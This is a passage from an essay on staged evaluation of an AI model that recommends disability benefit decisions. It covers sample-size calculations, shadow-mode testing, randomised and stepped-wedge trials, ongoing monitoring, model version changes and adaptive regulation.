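Here $n$ is the number of claims in each group, $p_1$ is the current rate of wrongful denials, and $p_2$ is the higher rate that the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise to $p_2$. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many claims.

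Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% requires about 42,700 claims in each group. That is close to the 39,000 needed to detect a one-point change in the share of claims that succeed. The numbers are similar, even though this rise is only a fifth as large, because rare outcomes vary less by chance.

The formula assumes that a lottery assigns each claim separately. If the agency gives the model to whole offices, it must multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the same factor as for randomising examiners, where $m$ is now the number of claims per office and $\rho$ is the intra-office correlation. This correlation arises because claims from one office share staff, managers and local doctors. With 200 claims per office and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 2.99.

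| Rise to detect | Claims per group, assigned one by one | Claims per group, assigned by office | Offices per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 | 35 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 23,200 | 116 |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 42,700 | 128,000 | 640 |

Detecting the smallest rise would therefore require every office in the country to take part for a quarter. Running a smaller trial for longer would not help. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, the number of offices in each group must exceed $n\rho$, which is 427 here. Extra claims from the same offices would improve the estimates for those offices without showing how other offices differ from them.

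These figures are approximate. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises particular care when the outcome is rare and suggests checking the design by simulation. The correlation is also a guess until the agency measures it, and if it were 0.02, the factor would be about five.

The threshold for false alarms is also debatable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. With 42,700 claims in each group, that would lower the chance of detecting the rise from 80% to about 50%. A strict threshold makes sense when a vendor says a model helps people, but using it to test for harm would make harm easier to miss.

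### Stage 1: past claims

Old decisions do not reliably show which answers were right. If the agency denied a claim and the claimant never appealed, nobody knows whether the denial was correct, and the claims that were appealed aren't typical of the rest. The agency could instead draw 3,000 closed files at random and have a panel of doctors and senior examiners decide them again without seeing the original decision. It would also need to remove everything added to the file after that decision, or the model might find the answer in an appeal letter.

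Examiners would have wrongly denied about 30 of these claims, and the model's total could easily be ten higher or lower by chance. Evaluators can therefore use this stage to reject a bad model, but not to show that a model is as good as the examiners.

It also tests for severe errors, such as recommending denial when the file shows that the claimant is terminally ill. If the model makes no such error in 3,000 files, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit for the true rate at three divided by the number of files, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 files would contain three errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The model could therefore make no severe errors in the test and still make almost 1,000 in a million claims.

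*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of the files concern epilepsy, finding no errors in them rules out only error rates above 1 in 50 for claimants with epilepsy. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that finding no harm means little unless people looked for it thoroughly.

### Stage 2: live claims with the output hidden

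In "shadow mode", the model processes real claims as they arrive, but staff don't see its recommendations. Hospitals already do this. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which doctors couldn't see an AI system's findings, so its performance could be measured on current patients without affecting their care.

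In three months, 40 offices would supply 8,000 claims. The panel would read the files on which the model and the examiner disagreed. It would also read a random sample of the others, because the model and the examiner could make the same mistake. These claims could reveal problems that old files don't contain, such as a new form the model misreads. If the panel found that an examiner had wrongly denied a claim, the agency should reopen it.

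*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent test cannot directly show whether a tool saves staff time. It also cannot show how examiners respond to a recommendation. The agency would have to write many of its own rules for this stage, because a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in health care.

### Stage 3: a randomised trial with examiners

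In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested an algorithm in an American child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult the algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for a child's risk of entering foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it drew their attention to other information, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

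The tool was a single-purpose statistical model, so the result is weak evidence about language models. But it shows that researchers can randomise decision support even when a mistake could leave a child in danger. It also shows the value of measuring an outcome that the agency using the tool does not record itself, in this case hospital admissions.

The benefits agency could start by having ten examiners use the system for a month, with supervisors checking every decision. Medicine has a reporting checklist, DECIDE-AI, for this kind of early live test. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it, and it covers usefulness, safety, how people use the system, and preparation for a larger trial. The agency could then fix any problems it found, such as a confusing screen, before the main trial.

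The cheapest design for the main trial would show each examiner the recommendation for a random half of their claims. But examiners might carry habits from the assisted claims over to the rest. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They show that randomising individual decisions gives biased results if people gradually come to trust a tool too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when to rely on it.

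Randomising the examiners would be better. The 160 examiners in the 40 offices would decide 100 claims each in six months, giving 8,000 claims per group. If the correlation between claims decided by the same examiner is 0.02, the trial could detect a rise from 1.0% to about 1.9%. It would miss a small harm but should detect a disastrous one before the model reaches the other 1,240 offices. Kelly and colleagues warn that people in a control group may use AI without permission, so the agency would also need to check for this.

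The choice of outcome can also mislead. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives a hypothetical example in which AI flags suspicious grant applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. The share of rejected applicants who appeal and win is the same in both groups. The guidance takes this as a sign that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

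That seems wrong. If 4% of rejected applicants won on appeal in each group, officers with the system would have wrongly rejected 80 of the 2,000 people they turned down, compared with 40 of 1,000 for officers without it. The benefits agency should therefore count wrongful denials per 100 claims decided, not per 100 denials. Some people also give up without appealing, so reviewers who do not know which group a claim was in should read all the denied files.

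*Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938*, a probiotic trial, shows how to set a stopping rule in advance. Experts estimated how often people normally have each side effect, and the researchers calculated how many cases would halt the trial for a safety board review. For the 30 people taking the probiotic, the limit was 29 cases of fever but only three of sepsis.

The benefits agency would expect 20 wrongful denials in its first 2,000 assisted claims, and would pause at 30. It would pause more than 90 times in 100 if the model had doubled the rate of wrongful denials, and a few times in 100 if the model had made no difference.

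### Stage 4: offices with random start dates

In a stepped-wedge trial, every office starts without the model, and offices switch to it in random order until all have it. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019) illustrates the design with ten sites that switch in five steps. The benefits agency could divide its offices by lottery into eight groups of 160, with one group switching each quarter.

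The weakness of this design is that claims decided without the model come earlier, on average, than claims decided with it. If a recession brought in harder claims during the second year, the trial could wrongly attribute the extra mistakes to the model. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, therefore usually prefer an ordinary trial in which half the sites get the new system and half do not. They accept a stepped wedge when, for example, an organisation has to roll something out gradually anyway or would not otherwise agree to randomise. The agency probably could not train more than 5,000 examiners at once, so it meets the first condition.

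Pausing halfway would give the agency much of the benefit of both designs. After four quarters, 640 offices would have the model and 640 would not. At 200 claims per office, each group would have 128,000 claims, enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% by comparing offices in the same quarter. No more offices would start using the model until the appeals from that quarter had finished.

A model that made no difference would still fail the halfway test about one time in six by chance. The board should therefore be able to extend the comparison instead of abandoning the model. But a second quarter of claims would provide only about a fifth more information, because the claims would come from the same offices.

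*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that there is no ethical justification for delaying something at some sites just to measure its effect if people already know it works. That objection would not apply to the benefits agency, because Stage 3 could not rule out a small harm.

### Stage 5: monitoring with a human control group

A tool can stop working when conditions change. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends which of Switzerland's 26 cantons a refugee should live in to have the best chance of finding work. From January 2020 to June 2023, placement officers saw either the software's recommendation or a random one that respected the same kind of quotas, without knowing which.

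Over three years, refugees in the control group were employed 22.3% of the time, and those in the software group 2.2 percentage points more. People placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no clear benefit, but those placed later gained 3.9 points. The researchers think the pandemic had made the software's older data misleading, which is plausible, though they had not planned the comparison in advance. The control group let them separate the software's effect from changes in the job market. The effect was close to zero at first and grew over the three years, so evaluators might have concluded from a one-year pilot that the software was useless.

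Officers followed 97% of the recommendations they saw, even though about half were effectively random. They had little information that could have led them to disagree, but the high rate is still a reason not to rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes.

The benefits agency could randomly choose 2% of claims, or 20,000 a year, for examiners to decide without the model. That would be enough to detect a 0.2-point rise each year. However, if examiners had lost some of their skill, their unassisted decisions would get worse and the model would look better than it should.

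Wang and Baiocchi suggest a way to measure whether using a tool affects people's skill. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at random times. Researchers then compare those who have just lost the tool with those who never had it. The agency would therefore need some examiners who never used the model. These examiners could also train others if the model had to be withdrawn.

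### When the model changes during the trial

Stages 3 and 4 would take at least two and a half years, and vendors replace their models faster than that. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the version for the length of a trial, which would require a contract obliging the vendor to keep that version available. The Swiss researchers retrained their software about every three months on new data, but kept its inputs, goal and method the same. Their trial therefore tested both the software and the procedure for updating it. This approach is harder with a vendor's language model, because a new version can differ in ways the agency does not know about.

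The best answer is probably to run both versions on the same claims, with the new one in shadow mode. If their recommendations differ on 0.1% of claims, the new version cannot add more than 0.1 percentage points to the rate of wrongly recommended denials, and the panel would need to read only those files. If they differ on 5% of claims, the agency should go back to Stage 3. It could set these limits in advance, as medical device makers do in change control plans. The board would also have to review the new version's reasons, because a more persuasive explanation could change examiners' decisions even when the recommendation is the same.

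### Approving the use instead of the model

Passing all five stages would show only that a model could safely recommend decisions on the kinds of claim in the trial. The same model could also write letters to claimants or look for fraud, so the board should approve the model only for a particular use.

The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, asks researchers to state the medical condition, the patients, the intended users and where the system fits into care. An approval for the benefits agency could be just as specific, such as allowing one version of the model to advise trained examiners on first claims from adults with physical conditions, after the examiner has read the medical evidence. Appeals, claims for children and automatic decisions would each need separate approval.

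Software can enforce part of this by giving examiners access to the model only inside the claims system, with fixed instructions. It can't stop someone from typing a claimant's details into a chatbot on their phone.

An agency with hundreds of uses for AI could not reasonably put each one through all five stages. Low-stakes uses, such as booking rooms, could share one simple approval. A new high-stakes use could rely on some earlier evidence. If Stage 1 showed that the model reads doctors' handwriting well, the agency would not need to test that again, but it would still have to find out how staff respond to the new output. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* has four levels, starting with tests of the model itself. It similarly advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact studies too early.

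### Effects on whole institutions

A trial that randomises claims or examiners can miss effects that spread beyond the group using the model. If the model speeds up decisions and sends more denied claimants to the same appeal tribunal, claimants in the control group would also wait longer, and comparing the two groups' waiting times would hide the harm.

The Swiss trial avoided a similar problem by giving each group its own identical quota of places in every canton, so refugees in one group could not take places from the other. The agency could likewise reserve separate hearing dates for each group.

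Other effects appear only when a whole region uses the model. For example, doctors may learn which phrases lead to a favourable recommendation. The agency could randomise regions, but there are few of them. With ten regions in each group and a correlation of 0.01 between claims from the same region, the smallest rise the trial could detect would be from 1.0% to about 2.7%, however many claims it included.

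For such cases, the UK Government guidance suggests methods that do not need a control group. In "outcome harvesting", evaluators collect evidence of what has changed and work backwards to find out whether the AI contributed. This can reveal effects that nobody had thought to look for, though it cannot measure them precisely.

### Emergencies and military uses

Randomised trials are sometimes possible in emergencies. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* describes stepped-wedge and other designs in which researchers assign whole hospitals or departments in advance, so nobody has to decide a patient's assignment during treatment. A benefits agency could similarly hold a lottery in advance to decide which offices would use a model if a flood brought in thousands of claims.

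An unexpected crisis may leave no time for the first four stages. The agency could then allow temporary use of the AI, keep records of every recommendation and decision, and let the permission expire when the crisis ends. Otherwise, the temporary use could become permanent without the AI ever going through those stages.

Armed forces cannot randomly assign an untested model to real decisions about whom to attack, but they can randomly assign it to teams in exercises. They can also run it in shadow mode during real operations and compare its output with what investigators later establish. Evaluators with security clearance could do both without publishing the details. But exercises lack the fear and confusion of combat, as well as an enemy who adapts to the model, and shadow mode cannot show how commanders would respond to the model's advice. A military use that cannot go beyond Stage 2 should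 therefore get a much narrower approval than one that can.

### Who would pay

Reviewing denied claims would probably be the largest expense in Stage 3. If examiners denied half of the 16,000 claims and each file took an hour to review, the work would take about five people a year. If the model saved 15 minutes per claim nationally, it would save 250,000 hours a year, and the review would use about 3% of that time. Leaving 2% of claims to unassisted examiners would reduce the annual saving by about 2%. An agency that couldn't afford this evaluation would have a weak financial case for buying the model.

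A Princeton University research centre funded Grimon and Mills's trial, but research grants are an unreliable way to pay for permanent monitoring. The agency could instead set aside part of the contract price or charge the vendor a fee, as long as the review board chose the evaluators.

Small agencies could run a joint trial. The UK Government guidance also describes a cheap design for an office with 12 officers, in which a daily lottery picks six to use the AI. After 20 working days, the officers would have done 120 days of work with the AI and 120 without. The guidance warns that switching back and forth could confuse staff, and a trial with so few cases would detect only a very large effect.

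### Adaptive regulation

Rules for a new technology have to change as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default, meaning that regulators periodically review and update their rules. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) also want regulators to keep observing and adjusting.

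*Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. When making a rule, an agency would separate what it can estimate now, what it can learn only by watching the results, and what depends on values. It would then publish a plan for learning and dates for review. The proposal responds to US agencies' habit of forecasting a rule's effects carefully but seldom checking them afterwards. One study it cites found that for 9 of 13 environmental rules, companies complied in ways the regulator had not expected.

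For the disability model, the agency could estimate the cost of the software and learn the rate of wrongful denials from the trials. No trial could show whether 0.2 points is an acceptable limit, because that depends on how much weight people give to faster decisions for everyone compared with wrongful denials for a few. The agency should therefore state the limit openly and let the legislature challenge it.

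The reviews in *Evidence-First Regulation* are not binding, which seems too weak for decisions like these. Officials who ignored legal advice about Robodebt could also have ignored a scheduled review. In the five-stage plan, the remaining offices cannot start using the model until the board certifies that it has passed.

Rules that change often can also be hard for vendors to plan around, and lobbyists can use each review to weaken them. Publishing the pass marks before the results arrive reduces both problems, because everyone knows which results will lead to which changes. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns that people may try to get around a rule. An agency could call the model's recommendation a "summary" to avoid the stages, so the rule should apply to any output that examiners rely on to decide a claim.
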